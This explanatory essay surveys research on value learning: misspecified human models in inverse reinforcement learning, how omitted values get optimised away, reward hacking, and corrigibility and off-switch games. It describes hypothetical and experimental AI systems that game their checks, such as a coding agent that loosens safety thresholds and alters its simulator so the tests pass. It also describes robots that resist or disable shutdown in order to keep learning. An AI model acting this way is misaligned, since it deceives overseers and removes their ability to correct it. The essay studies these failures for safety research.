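- She is perfectly rational, and what she wants is to do exactly what she does.
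- She is perfectly anti-rational, and what she wants is to avoid doing what she does.

Each of these implausible explanations needs little more than a description of the person's behaviour, which every full explanation has to contain anyway. A sensible explanation also has to say which of her actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. Reversing both the reward function and the planner in any sensible explanation gives another explanation of about the same length.

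The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, because one could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that sensible explanations are more complex, citing the variety of human biases and of people's judgements about them as evidence. But the sign reversal does not depend on that conjecture, and it is enough to show that simplicity alone won't find the right objective. They conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or what counts as a mistake, and that observation alone cannot supply these assumptions. People must share some of them, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

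### How wrong can the theory be?

The standard choice formula is one such assumption, and it is certainly not exactly true. Skalse and Abate (2023) report in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that earlier work had found observable differences between human data and data generated from the standard models. (Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from behaviour.) Skalse and Abate worked out which errors a learner can tolerate if it knows exactly how the person behaves.

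If the learner only needs to find the best course of action, the formula works for anyone who takes the best action more often than any other action, whatever pattern her mistakes follow. If the learner needs to rank all courses of action correctly, the formula tolerates a wrong value of β but no other error. A learner that assumes flawless choices tolerates no error. The Lunar Lander players don't meet even the first condition if they usually choose too little sideways thrust.

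The learner must also know how much the person discounts the future and what each of her actions leads to. A discount rate γ of 0.99 means a reward counts for 1% less with each step of delay. Skalse and Abate proved that nearly every reasonable model must have both γ and the effects of each action exactly right to guarantee that it finds the best course of action. They presumed that a nearly correct γ would give a nearly correct result, but left that for later work.

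*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) is less reassuring than the earlier work. It measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all courses of action the same way. If the assumed discount factor γ differs at all from the person's, the learner cannot guarantee an error below 0.5, which Skalse and Abate call very large. The same is true if the learner is slightly wrong about what actions lead to.

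A small error in the learner's assumptions can cause a large error in the values it infers. Suppose a person's discount factor is 0.99 per step and the learner assumes 0.98. To explain how much effort she puts into a goal 50 steps away, the learner has to overestimate the goal's value by a factor of (0.99/0.98)⁵⁰, or about 1.7. For a goal 500 steps away, the factor is about 160.

These are worst cases over all the reward functions a person might have, and some may do little harm because the distance doesn't measure how strongly the person cares. With two options whose feature values differ by 1 and β = 1, someone with a weight of 0.01 picks the first option 50.25% of the time, and someone with a weight of −0.01 picks it 49.75% of the time. A tiny error in observing their choices could reverse the inferred preference, which is a total failure by this distance even though neither person cares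 much.

Hong and colleagues looked for both the worst case and a more typical one. Their worst case is as bad as the others. For any problem with continuous actions, any assumed model of the person and any data set, they can construct a person who is arbitrarily close to the assumed model but whose inferred reward has a squared error more than half the largest possible. The construction is contrived, though, because it changes the person's probabilities at exactly the actions that appear in the data and leaves nearly identical actions alone.

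To exclude such cases, they assume that a person's choice probabilities respond smoothly to her reward. (The technical condition is strong log-concavity.) Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes her switch to vanilla. Under this assumption,

average of (θ_learned − θ_true)² ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between the real person and the model

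where c > 0 says how strongly the condition holds. Halving the error in the model of the person halves the bound on the error in the reward.

However, the bound can be too loose to help. Hong and colleagues also derive a formula for how much divergence a wrong γ can cause. With five possible actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount rates of 0.98 and 0.99, the formula allows up to 500 nats per decision. By comparison, both wrong hypotheses in the push example were within 0.1 nats of the truth.

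In their experiments, the errors were much smaller than the worst cases would suggest. When they simulated people who were short-sighted, had false beliefs about the effects of their actions or were still learning the task, small errors in the assumed model of the person went with small errors in the inferred reward. They also trained a program to imitate the pooled flights of real Lunar Lander players. As they moved the assumed model step by step from an expert pilot towards this imitation, the inferred position of the landing pad became steadily more accurate.

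Skalse and Abate object that the bound measures the distance between reward parameters, which can be tiny for two reward functions with opposite rankings. They also say that Hong and colleagues leave the smoothness condition mostly unexamined and assume that a single reward function fits the data best. These are fair criticisms of the theorem, but the experiments are still some evidence because, unlike the worst-case proofs, they include real people. Better models of people probably help in tasks like the ones tested.

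But each experiment had only one unknown number, such as the position of the pad, and the learner was given its meaning. The right objective was always in the hypothesis space. The results suggest that a somewhat wrong model of the person can do little harm when no feature is missing, but they don't show what happens when one is. Hong and colleagues warn that anyone who relies on the bound where its conditions fail could get a catastrophically bad inference without knowing it.

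### Can a large network represent everything?

These problems may be partly due to small, hand-made models. A large neural network can approximate a huge range of functions, so it has a better chance of finding the missing feature if the inputs contain it and the feedback depends on it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) also cites an experiment by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which more accurate models of human behaviour reduced the error in the inferred reward.

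Capacity can't make up for missing inputs, though, and it can hide the fact that they are missing. In the push example, A predicted 80 lowering pushes because its strength of preference was fixed at βθ = 1.39 in the standard formula, if lowering the arm changes the height feature by 1. A more flexible learner would adjust the strength to 0.85, which predicts exactly the 70 pushes observed. That removes the mismatch that could have revealed the error, but the learner still infers that she wants the arm lower. It could find the error by checking whether the pushes depend on where she is sitting, but its inputs don't include her position. Similarly, the feeding robot's reward model in Tien and colleagues' experiments used joint angles to account for judgements about food it could not observe.

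Data can be missing too. Dragan, who co-wrote the Lunar Lander study, gives an example in her talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*. A robot that never encounters lava in training has no reason to believe that lava is good or bad, and it may later meet some on the shortest path to its goal. She also describes features that are good in small amounts and bad in large ones, such as persuasion. Suppose the true value of an amount x of persuasion is 4x − x², and training only includes amounts between 0 and 1. Over that range the value rises with x, so a network that learned 3x would rank every pair of amounts correctly. It would go wrong only with larger amounts, much as the feeding robot's reward model went wrong once the spoon had passed the mouth. The network can represent 4x − x², but the training comparisons give it no reason to choose that over 3x.

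A richer hypothesis space also makes this kind of ambiguity worse, because it leaves more objectives consistent with the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate point out that even with a correct model of the person, several reward functions typically fit equally well. If the network also has to learn how the person makes choices, Armstrong and Mindermann's silly explanations become possible again. A large network may still avoid them, but only because of its training method or its designers' assumptions, since the behaviour alone doesn't rule them out. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn people's biases from their behaviour on several similar tasks, and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge of the biases.

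Dragan recommends that the learner keep a full range of possible reward functions instead of settling on one. In the persuasion example, the learner would keep both 3x and 4x − x² as possibilities and remain uncertain about what large amounts are worth. She adds that this does not help when feedback is biased in a consistent direction, because the learner will still infer the wrong objective.

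## How much harm can one omitted value do?

Omitting a value does little harm if nothing the system does affects it. The omission becomes a problem when the system can trade that value for something its objective rewards. *OptArgus* (2026) catalogues mistakes that language models make when they turn planning problems into mathematics. One example is a staffing plan whose objective omits the cost of firing people. The software that solves the problem treats layoffs as free, so its plan may repeatedly fire and rehire workers to adjust capacity.

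Russell's rule of thumb was that a system optimizing an incomplete objective will often push the omitted variables to extremes. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a formal version, with conditions under which the resulting loss has no limit.

### An objective with missing parts

In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world's state s, each measured so that more of it raises her utility U(s). Resources are limited, so the state must satisfy a constraint C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. Once the resources run out, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

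A person who can't change the world herself gives a robot a proxy objective. The proxy rises with J of the L attributes she cares about and ignores the rest. The robot then changes the world gradually, always staying within the constraint on which states are possible, until the proxy is as high as it can go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about how the robot searches.

They prove in their first theorem that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher, so the process would not have settled. If passing closer to the person always saves the cup arm a little time, an arm rewarded only for speed will end up brushing against her.

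Whether that is a disaster depends on how bad the floor is. The second theorem gives the conditions under which it is. For any level of utility u, the theorem requires the set of feasible states that are at least that good to be compact. Here this means that the set doesn't stretch out forever in any direction, so the world eventually becomes either impossible or worse than u. If that holds for every u, then optimising any incomplete proxy eventually drives utility down to u or lower, however low u is, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. If it fails for some u, there is an incomplete proxy that a robot can push to its maximum while utility keeps returning to u or better.

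The condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resource used on it. The condition is met if each attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows, utility and resource use are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and the resources needed to increase an attribute by one unit never approach zero. Without diminishing returns, an omission can be harmless. If U = s₁ + s₂ and the constraint is s₁ + s₂ ≤ 0, a robot can trade s₂ for s₁ one for one forever without making the person worse off.

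### Early gains and later losses

Now keep that constraint but give the person diminishing returns:

U = 2 − exp(−s₁) − exp(−s₂)

The proxy rewards only s₁. The robot starts at (−2, 2), where the person has too little s₁ and plenty of s₂, and it exchanges s₂ for s₁.

| s₁ (rewarded) | s₂ (omitted) | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | −5.5 |
| −1 | 1 | −1.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | −1.1 |
| 2 | −2 | −5.5 |
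| 3 | −3 | −18.1 |
| 5 | −5 | −146.4 |

For the first two steps, the proxy completely matches the person's preferences. Anyone who tested the robot over that range would conclude that s₁ was a good objective and might let the robot run. By s₁ = 2 all the gains are lost, and after that each step does nearly three times as much harm as the one before.

The outcome depends heavily on how low s₂ can go. If s₂ could not fall below −1, the robot would stop at (1, −1) with a utility of −1.1, well above where it started. An incomplete objective can therefore be better than having no robot if the world limits how much of the omitted attribute can be lost.

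Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and the community's well-being, but reward only the first two. Users' limited attention is modeled by capping the sum of the squares of the four amounts at 100. If the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), total utility is 16. As the system shifts attention to revenue and engagement, utility climbs to 20 at (5, 5, 5, 5), then falls to about 14.1 when diversity and well-being reach zero. Utility again rises and then falls, but the loss is small, and it can't grow without limit because no attribute can exceed 10.

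### Two remedies and their price

One remedy is to forbid the robot from changing anything its objective omits. If the proxy is the person's real utility function with the omitted attributes held at their current values, the two functions agree on every state the robot is allowed to reach, so every gain in the proxy is an equal gain for the person.

Keeping the omitted attributes fixed makes the robot safe but can make it useless. At (−2, 2) all the resources are in use, so a robot that must keep s₂ at 2 can't raise s₁, and the person misses out on an improvement of 5.5. The robot also has to protect many attributes that nobody has listed. Practical methods for limiting side effects approximate this by limiting how much the robot changes the world as a whole.

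The other remedy is to keep changing the proxy. A wasteful robot might still destroy a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a rewarded one, and the best guarantee against such a robot comes from switching it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which gives up an omitted attribute only in exchange for something the proxy rewards. They prove that if the proxy contains the J attributes with the highest current sensitivity, any sufficiently small improvement in the proxy also improves the person's utility. She can keep choosing a new proxy after each small change in the world until the J + 1 highest sensitivities are equal.

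In the two-attribute example, the sensitivities start at about 7.4 for s₁ and 0.14 for s₂, so rewarding s₁ is the right choice. At (0, 0), both sensitivities are 1 and the robot should stop. A person who checks each time s₁ rises by 1 can stop it there, but one who waits until s₁ has risen by 5 finds the world at (3, −3).

This remedy requires frequent attention from someone who knows what matters most at each moment, including things the proxy leaves out. The robot must also work slowly compared with her reactions and must not interfere when she changes its objective. Combining the two remedies makes the process converge on the best feasible state, but only if the assumptions behind both hold.

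The guarantee is also limited for value learning because, in this model, the person sees the whole state and can put any attribute into the next proxy, though not all of them at once. If the cup arm cannot measure distance, or nobody has realised that distance matters, she cannot add distance to the proxy, and the guarantee does not apply.

### Could an incomplete proxy be safe?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that harm is certain in a restricted class of worlds. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, cover all environments with finitely many states and actions, but only ask whether harm is possible. They call a true reward and a proxy hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that the two rewards put in opposite order:

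V_proxy(π) > V_proxy(π′) but V_true(π) < V_true(π′)

where V is a policy's average total reward. If no such pair exists, improving the proxy can never make things worse.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy leaves out only the kitchen, it never scores one set of rooms above another that the owner values more. If it also leaves out the bedroom, it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse. In this simple setting, an omission is safe as long as the omitted things are together worth no more than any single included thing.

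Even that modest guarantee disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot always cleans the attic and bedroom and never the kitchen. It scores 2 on the first proxy and is worth 2 to the owner. Another always cleans the attic and kitchen, and cleans the bedroom 99% of the time. It scores 1.99 but is worth 2.99. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all randomised policies are available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. Considering only policies that score nearly as well as possible doesn't help. But for any finite set of policies in which at least two behave differently, there is an unhackable proxy that neither gives every policy the same value nor ranks them exactly as the true reward does.

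This is much less serious than an unlimited loss. In the cleaning example, a robot that maximises the first proxy still cleans two rooms, so the owner loses at most a clean kitchen. Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts a policy with a low proxy score and a high true value as a problem even if no robot would ever find it. For example, they don't expect a dishwashing robot to discover a solution to climate change. A hackable proxy also won't necessarily be hacked.

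Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proxies ignore some attributes entirely. Neth (2026) reviewed their work and, according to *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026), found it insightful but wanted to see proxies that respond to every attribute in a simplified way. Cross and colleagues give a condition under which some proxies of that kind are catastrophic too.

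Their simplest result doesn't use attributes. An AI system gives each state of the world a value between 0 and 1, and its training guarantees that it disagrees with people on at most a fraction β of states. If people regard no state as perfect and don't value all states equally, a single wrong value is enough for a catastrophic proxy, meaning one whose optimisation drives human value to its minimum. For example, suppose a railway junction with two switches has four settings, which people value at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for a crash, 0. The system agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1. If it picks settings with probability proportional to exp(k × value), where k is its optimising power, the chance of a crash is 25% at k = 0, about 70% at k = 10 and over 99% at k = 50.

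With 20 switches there are over a million settings, and ruling out this kind of proxy means getting every one of them right. If people consider a quarter of the settings perfect, the system can be wrong about roughly a quarter before a catastrophic proxy becomes possible. These results show only that such proxies can exist. A single error is catastrophic only if it makes the system rank the worst setting highest, and the theorem doesn't give the probability that training will produce that error.

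### How much would a safe objective have to say?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to estimate how hard catastrophe is to avoid, rather than just show that it is possible. They consider objectives that judge only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. In one example, a coding agent maintains an energy grid's software. Its proxy objective counts power cuts and checks that the code passes simulation tests. Most of the cuts are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designers could patch this failure once they knew of it, but there are too many other possible failures to list in advance.

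One definition of catastrophe compares a system's performance with that of two ignorant systems. An untrained humanoid robot knows nothing about the world, so it falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A very capable robot with a random objective rearranges the world to suit that objective, which is probably terrible. Performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold v that lies between the performance of these two robots.

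Their main theorem is a lower limit on how much information a proxy must contain about the true objective if a fully capable agent is to stay above the threshold:

bits ≥ (1/p) × [v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))]

Here q measures how well things go when a capable agent optimises a random objective, with a margin for how much that varies. The bracket grows as q shrinks, that is, as acceptable outcomes become rarer. The number p is the highest average chance the agent has of bringing about any particular outcome. If p is small, the objective has to identify about 1/p acceptable outcomes, because the agent probably can't reach any particular one.

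Marklund and colleagues suppose, as an illustration, that one outcome takes terabytes to describe and that the list needs millions or billions of entries. That seems to overstate what the formula requires. The bracketed term depends on how rare safe outcomes are, which can be very different from how long they take to describe. In their simplified case, each outcome is either safe or unsafe. If one in a thousand is safe, v is 0.5 and p is one in a billion, the bracketed term is about 4 bits and the total is about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. This is far less than billions of terabytes, but it is still a lot to ask of people, since a comparison between two outcomes supplies at most one bit. Nobody knows the right values of q and p.

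The theorem also assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of the others, so an agent that learns one collision is bad learns nothing about the next. Real learners generalise, and a second theorem allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes. Marklund and colleagues argue that the total remains enormous even then, because outcomes in the same group tend to be reachable or unreachable together. That step looks doubtful, because if even one broad group is nearly always reachable, such as the outcomes in which the robot stays where it is, p is close to 1 and the multiplier almost vanishes.

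Their third result is more hopeful. Under a mild condition, for any amount of information, however small, there is a proxy containing that much and a level of optimisation at which the agent does better than an ignorant one. This result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, matches the two-attribute example, where stopping anywhere between s₁ = −2 and s₁ = 2 leaves the person better off than at the start. But someone who can see only s₁ cannot tell where that range ends.

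### What happened in experiments

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested how harm changes with capability. They wrote a true reward for each of four simulations (traffic, the response to COVID-19, insulin treatment and an Atari game) and nine faulty proxies in total. Then they trained agents on the proxies, varying the size of the neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and measured the true reward. Five of the nine proxies led to a loss of true reward. In four of those five, the loss came suddenly, when a larger network switched to a different kind of behaviour.

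Two of the nine proxies left out a cost completely, and both did harm. In the COVID-19 simulation, the proxy counted public health and the economy but ignored political cost. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier than small ones, before there were visible signs of infection. This kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, which was an excellent result by the proxy, but the public might not accept such early measures. The insulin proxy counted health risk but ignored the expense of treatment, and its harm grew gradually. Only one of the four proxies that included the right considerations with the wrong weights did harm in this comparison. These results fit the idea that a weight of zero is more dangerous than a weight that is too small, though nine hand-picked cases can't establish a rule.

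Training on a flawed proxy sometimes led to good outcomes as well. In the Atari game, the proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, although the true score came partly from destroying enemies. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and collected enough points from checkpoints that the true score rose too. Some agents instead exploited a bug that halted the plane at the start of the level. Another Atari proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement, and longer training on it first raised the true reward and then lowered it, much as in the two-attribute example. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the proxy also tracks quality at first in language models, and that the later failure rarely looks like a total collapse.

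### Errors that do no harm

Most of these theorems concern a system that has pushed its proxy close to the limit. Language models train for a limited time from a starting point that is already fairly good, and Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that many errors in a reward then do no damage. They study policy gradient, the standard method for training language models by reinforcement learning. In their simplest setting, each possible output has a score that determines its probability, and during training the score grows at the rate

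π(y) × (r(y) − average reward)

where π(y) is the current probability of output y and r(y) is its proxy reward. An output whose reward is below average loses ground, so it generally doesn't matter if the proxy has its exact value wrong. An output that the model almost never produces barely moves, so a mistake about it has little effect either.

An omitted value may therefore do no harm for a while, if the model rarely does the things that would violate it. But this protection weakens quickly as training continues. Suppose the error is at most 1, in the units of the proof. For a training time of 1, a combined starting probability below about one in a million for the affected outputs is enough to keep the model's behaviour from shifting by more than one percentage point. For a training time of 2, the threshold falls to one in 24 billion. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so real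 models may tolerate higher starting probabilities.

Some errors in a proxy reward even help training. Suppose a mediocre answer has reward 0.8 and probability 10%, the best answer has reward 1 and probability 1%, and everything else has reward −1. The average reward is −0.8, so the mediocre answer's score grows at a rate of 0.16 and the best answer's at only 0.018. Training first concentrates on the mediocre answer and can stay there for a very long time. If a proxy wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, training skips it and concentrates on the best answer. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large, assuming a single prompt, exact gradients and outputs that have nothing in common.

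In one experiment with real language models, a small model had to satisfy two instructions at once. When it got half the reward for satisfying one, it sometimes learned to follow only the easier instruction. In other cases, half rewards worked and all-or-nothing rewards failed. In a larger test, four language models were trained with 13 reward models each to find which accuracy measure best predicted the improvement. Ignoring errors that are harmless according to the theory usually gave better predictions than plain accuracy, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

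That test used another reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. The trends were similar with a different reward model and with a GPT model as judge. This kind of experiment can measure the harm from errors that the stand-in detects, but if all the reward models leave out the same thing, the experiment won't show the resulting harm.

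## Does uncertainty about the objective keep a system correctable?

A person can limit the harm from a robot's incomplete objective by stopping the robot or changing its goal in time, but only if the robot lets her. A robot with a fixed objective usually achieves less of it when switched off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch. Researchers call a system corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown. Russell and colleagues have proposed making robots corrigible by leaving them uncertain about what people want.

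### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the proposal as a game in which a robot and a person each make one decision. The robot's goal is to maximise the person's utility, but it doesn't know exactly what she wants. It can immediately take an action worth U to her, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

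Suppose the robot is the cup arm, and lowering the cup is worth 1 to the person if she wants it lower and −1 if she doesn't. She always decides correctly.

| The arm's choice | She wants it lower | She doesn't | Average if the arm is 50% sure | Average if the arm is 99.6% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the cup at once | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.992 |
| Announce and wait | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.996 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

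The expected value of waiting is the average of max(U, 0), which is never less than zero or the average of U. It is greater than both if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her. The robot gets information about the sign of U from her decision, so it has a reason to leave the switch alone even without a rule requiring it to obey.

The result weakens if she can make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows where to go, and it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch. A robot that is certain of U should wait only if the person never makes a mistake. For cases in between, they assume that she follows the standard choice formula and that the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the best alternative is then

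Δ = σ² × (average slope of her response) − |μ| × (chance that she overrides the robot's best guess)

The slope is how quickly she becomes more likely to allow the action as its value rises. The first term is what the robot gains from her knowledge, and the second is what it would lose if her decisions were random.

More uncertainty makes the robot more likely to wait, but a robot made as uncertain as possible could not identify which actions were worth proposing. In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

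### What false confidence does to the incentive

The cup arm reached 99.6% confidence because it could not represent the person's wish for distance. At that confidence, it estimates that waiting for her possible veto is worth only 0.004 more than acting, down from 0.5 at the start. If asking her reduces the payoff by more than 0.004, perhaps by delaying the delivery, the arm acts without asking. But if the lower path actually bothers her half the time, her veto is worth 0.5, or 125 times the arm's estimate.

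The arm has even less reason to wait if it expects her to make mistakes. If she decides wrongly with probability ε, waiting is worth 0.996 − ε, so the arm should wait only if ε is below 0.004, its own probability of being wrong. In the standard choice formula, an error rate that low requires a rationality coefficient above about 5.5.

Pressing the switch might not change the arm's conclusion either. If the arm assumes that she makes mistakes 1% of the time, a press cuts the odds in favour of lowering the cup from 249 to 1 to about 2.5 to 1, so the arm would still treat her press as a probable mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) describes the same danger, in which a robot has less incentive to defer to a person if it is too certain of what she wants and knows that she is irrational.

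A robot can be hard to correct even if the right goal is among those it considers possible. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) describe a person and a robot taking turns to build one of two shapes from blocks. With two blocks left to place, shape A needs both at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants A, so she places a block at the side. A standard learner assumes that someone who wanted B would do the same half the time, so the odds in favour of A only double. If the robot started out 20% sure of A, it is now 33% sure, and it puts the last block on top. Placing her own block on top wouldn't help her, because A doesn't have one there. The robot makes the same mistake whenever it starts out more than two-thirds sure of B.

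Their solution is a robot that assumes she chooses moves partly to communicate. If she had wanted B, she could have made that clear by placing her block on top, so the robot takes a block at the side to mean A. In the limit of perfect rationality, the robot becomes certain of A after one move, however doubtful it was before. But her move can only pick out a goal already on the robot's list. If she wanted a third shape that the robot could not represent, it might become just as certain of a wrong goal.

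### Robots with missing features disobey too much

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that has to learn its objective from a person's orders. At each step, the person orders an action and the robot decides whether to obey. The robot's reward is a weighted sum of features, and only the person knows the weights. If she sometimes gives bad orders and the robot's model is right, the best robot disobeys some of them and gets her more reward than a blindly obedient one would. The paper calls this difference in reward the autonomy advantage.

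In the simulations, the person chose among ten actions that varied on ten features, with random feature values and weights. Her choices were fairly noisy, with a rationality coefficient of 0.5 in the notation used here. The robot acted on the maximum-likelihood estimate, the weights that made her past orders most probable. When its model included irrelevant extra features, the robot obeyed more than it would have with the right model, and its autonomy advantage still rose to the maximum. When its model lacked features, it obeyed less than it should have, and its advantage could become negative, meaning she would have been better off with a robot that always followed orders.

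Suppose, for example, that a user can order the cup arm to raise the cup, lower it or move it sideways, but the arm measures only height. Raising the cup is best if the weight on height is positive, and lowering it is best if the weight is negative. No nonzero weight makes moving sideways the best option, so an arm that acts on its estimate of the weight will not obey the one order that would keep it away from her.

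This failure can also serve as a warning that a robot lacks features. Milli and colleagues proved that a maximum-likelihood robot obeys the first order it receives if any weights at all would make that order the best choice. They put a generous limit on the size of the weights, since otherwise the estimate would grow without end. In their test, the robot obeys the first ten orders and works out, for each one, what it would have done if that order had been its only evidence. If its choices match nearly all the orders, it starts using its own judgement; otherwise, it probably lacks features and keeps obeying. In the simulations, robots with this test did better than ordinary maximum-likelihood robots when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

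The test can fail to detect a missing feature when the robot has many features or few actions. With one feature and ten actions, only the actions with the highest and lowest feature values can be best, so mismatches are common. But ten random points in nine dimensions are all corners of the shape they form, so with nine features every action is best for some set of weights. A robot that lacks one of the ten features would therefore pass the test in the paper's own setting. With only two actions, a robot with a single feature would pass.

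### Carey's counterexamples

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) asked whether uncertainty still protects people when a robot's software contains an error. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a framework also known as assistance games, a robot helps a person whose objective it has to infer. In Carey's example, the robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants. In 10% of robots, a programmer's sign error turns the −50 into 54.

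A faulty robot is uncertain whether the risky action is worth 2 or 54, but both are more than the alternative's value of 1, so it always takes the risky action, whatever the human orders. In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and the action's true value is −50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever orders she gives. Adding an off switch that the robot can ignore doesn't help, because the faulty robot values shutdown at 0, less than it expects from the risky action.

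If the robot is hard-coded to obey the off switch, she can order the safe action and then shut the robot down if it does the risky one instead. She gets 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if a faulty robot can avoid the situations where the switch works, it does so, and the average is negative again. Carey tried two ways to change this incentive:

- A large reward for shutting down makes even working robots shut themselves down, so she gets nothing.
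- A reward equal to what the robot expects to lose by shutting down works if avoiding the switch costs it slightly, but fails if avoiding the switch brings a slight gain.

The numbers are invented, so they don't indicate how often such faults occur. But a missing feature can remove the robot's incentive to defer, as the sign error does, if every objective the robot can represent makes a harmful action look good.

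Carey also found a way for a faulty robot to pass Milli and colleagues' test. Suppose its software treats two actions as one. The person always chooses the better action, and the robot predicts her choice perfectly because it cannot tell the two apart. Once it starts acting on its own judgement, it always performs the worse one. If the better action is shutting down, the robot will ignore every instruction to do so.

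He argued that shutdown should depend on a small module that engineers can verify and that should work even if the rest of the system has serious errors. The rest of the system must also have no incentive to remove the module. He thought such a system was feasible but did not present one. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes separate rewards in a strict order of priority, so that no amount of task reward can outweigh a safety reward. Designers still have to specify the safety rewards correctly, but that may be easier than specifying everything people care about.

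### Learning first and deferring never

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raises a different objection, which he calls the problem of fully updated deference. Even without a programming error, a capable system might prefer to learn what people know and then act without deferring to them.

Suppose a system considers three goals equally likely, and pursuing the right one is worth 1 while pursuing a wrong one is worth nothing. It starts on the first goal, and people reach for the off switch, so it learns that the first goal was wrong. Guessing between the other two is worth 0.5 on average. If people could achieve 60% of the true goal by themselves, letting them switch the system off is worth 0.6, so deferring is better than guessing. But the system could also avoid shutdown, watch people until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue that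 goal. If that is worth 0.95, it is better than deferring, and a system that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain.

The system defers only because it expects people's actions to reflect the true goal, and if they do, it can learn from them. Making it believe that it can't learn any more by watching would therefore remove its reason to defer. If no observation can resolve some of its uncertainty, the system eventually averages over the remaining possibilities and behaves as if it had a fixed objective.

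Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged part of this problem. In their game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. They noted that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn from those sources and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the absence of other sources as a third condition for deference, along with calibrated uncertainty and a reasonably rational person.

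Resisting shutdown in order to learn may not be a disaster. AI researcher Rohin Shah points out that a robot might disable its off switch and then do nothing until it understood why the person wanted to use it. He argues that very bad outcomes require the robot to become confident in the wrong objective. If it learns the right one, it will know that people don't want to be killed. The objection is therefore most serious when there is a specification gap, which is also when people most need to be able to correct the system.

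### Does a broad enough prior solve the problem?

In *Human Compatible*, Russell answers that the system should never give any possible objective a probability of zero. As Shah summarises it, the system could start with fairly simple hypotheses and add more when those explain the data badly. It might end with the universal prior, which gives some probability to every hypothesis a computer program can express. Shah thinks this could work in principle, but doubts that it is computationally feasible and asks how it would handle changing preferences.

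Russell and Yudkowsky argued about this in comments in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). The blog's example was a system that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It asks people for the colour, then kills them and makes the paperclips. Russell replied that a system could be certain of such an objective only if its designers had given every other objective zero probability. Yudkowsky answered that the system doesn't have to be certain, because it stops learning once gathering more evidence is no longer worthwhile. He expects any learning rule that anyone can currently state to end up far from human values. He added that a perfect rule would produce a system that does what people want, but still not one that lets them correct it.

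Russell also argued that a small error would be tolerable. If the system maximised an objective 0.1% different from the true one, people would still get 99.9% of the possible benefit, probably far more than they could achieve unaided. But he defines the difference by the result of maximising the objective, which assumes the result is good. An objective can be nearly right about most situations and still be disastrous to maximise, as when the railway controller in the previous section was wrong about a single switch setting.

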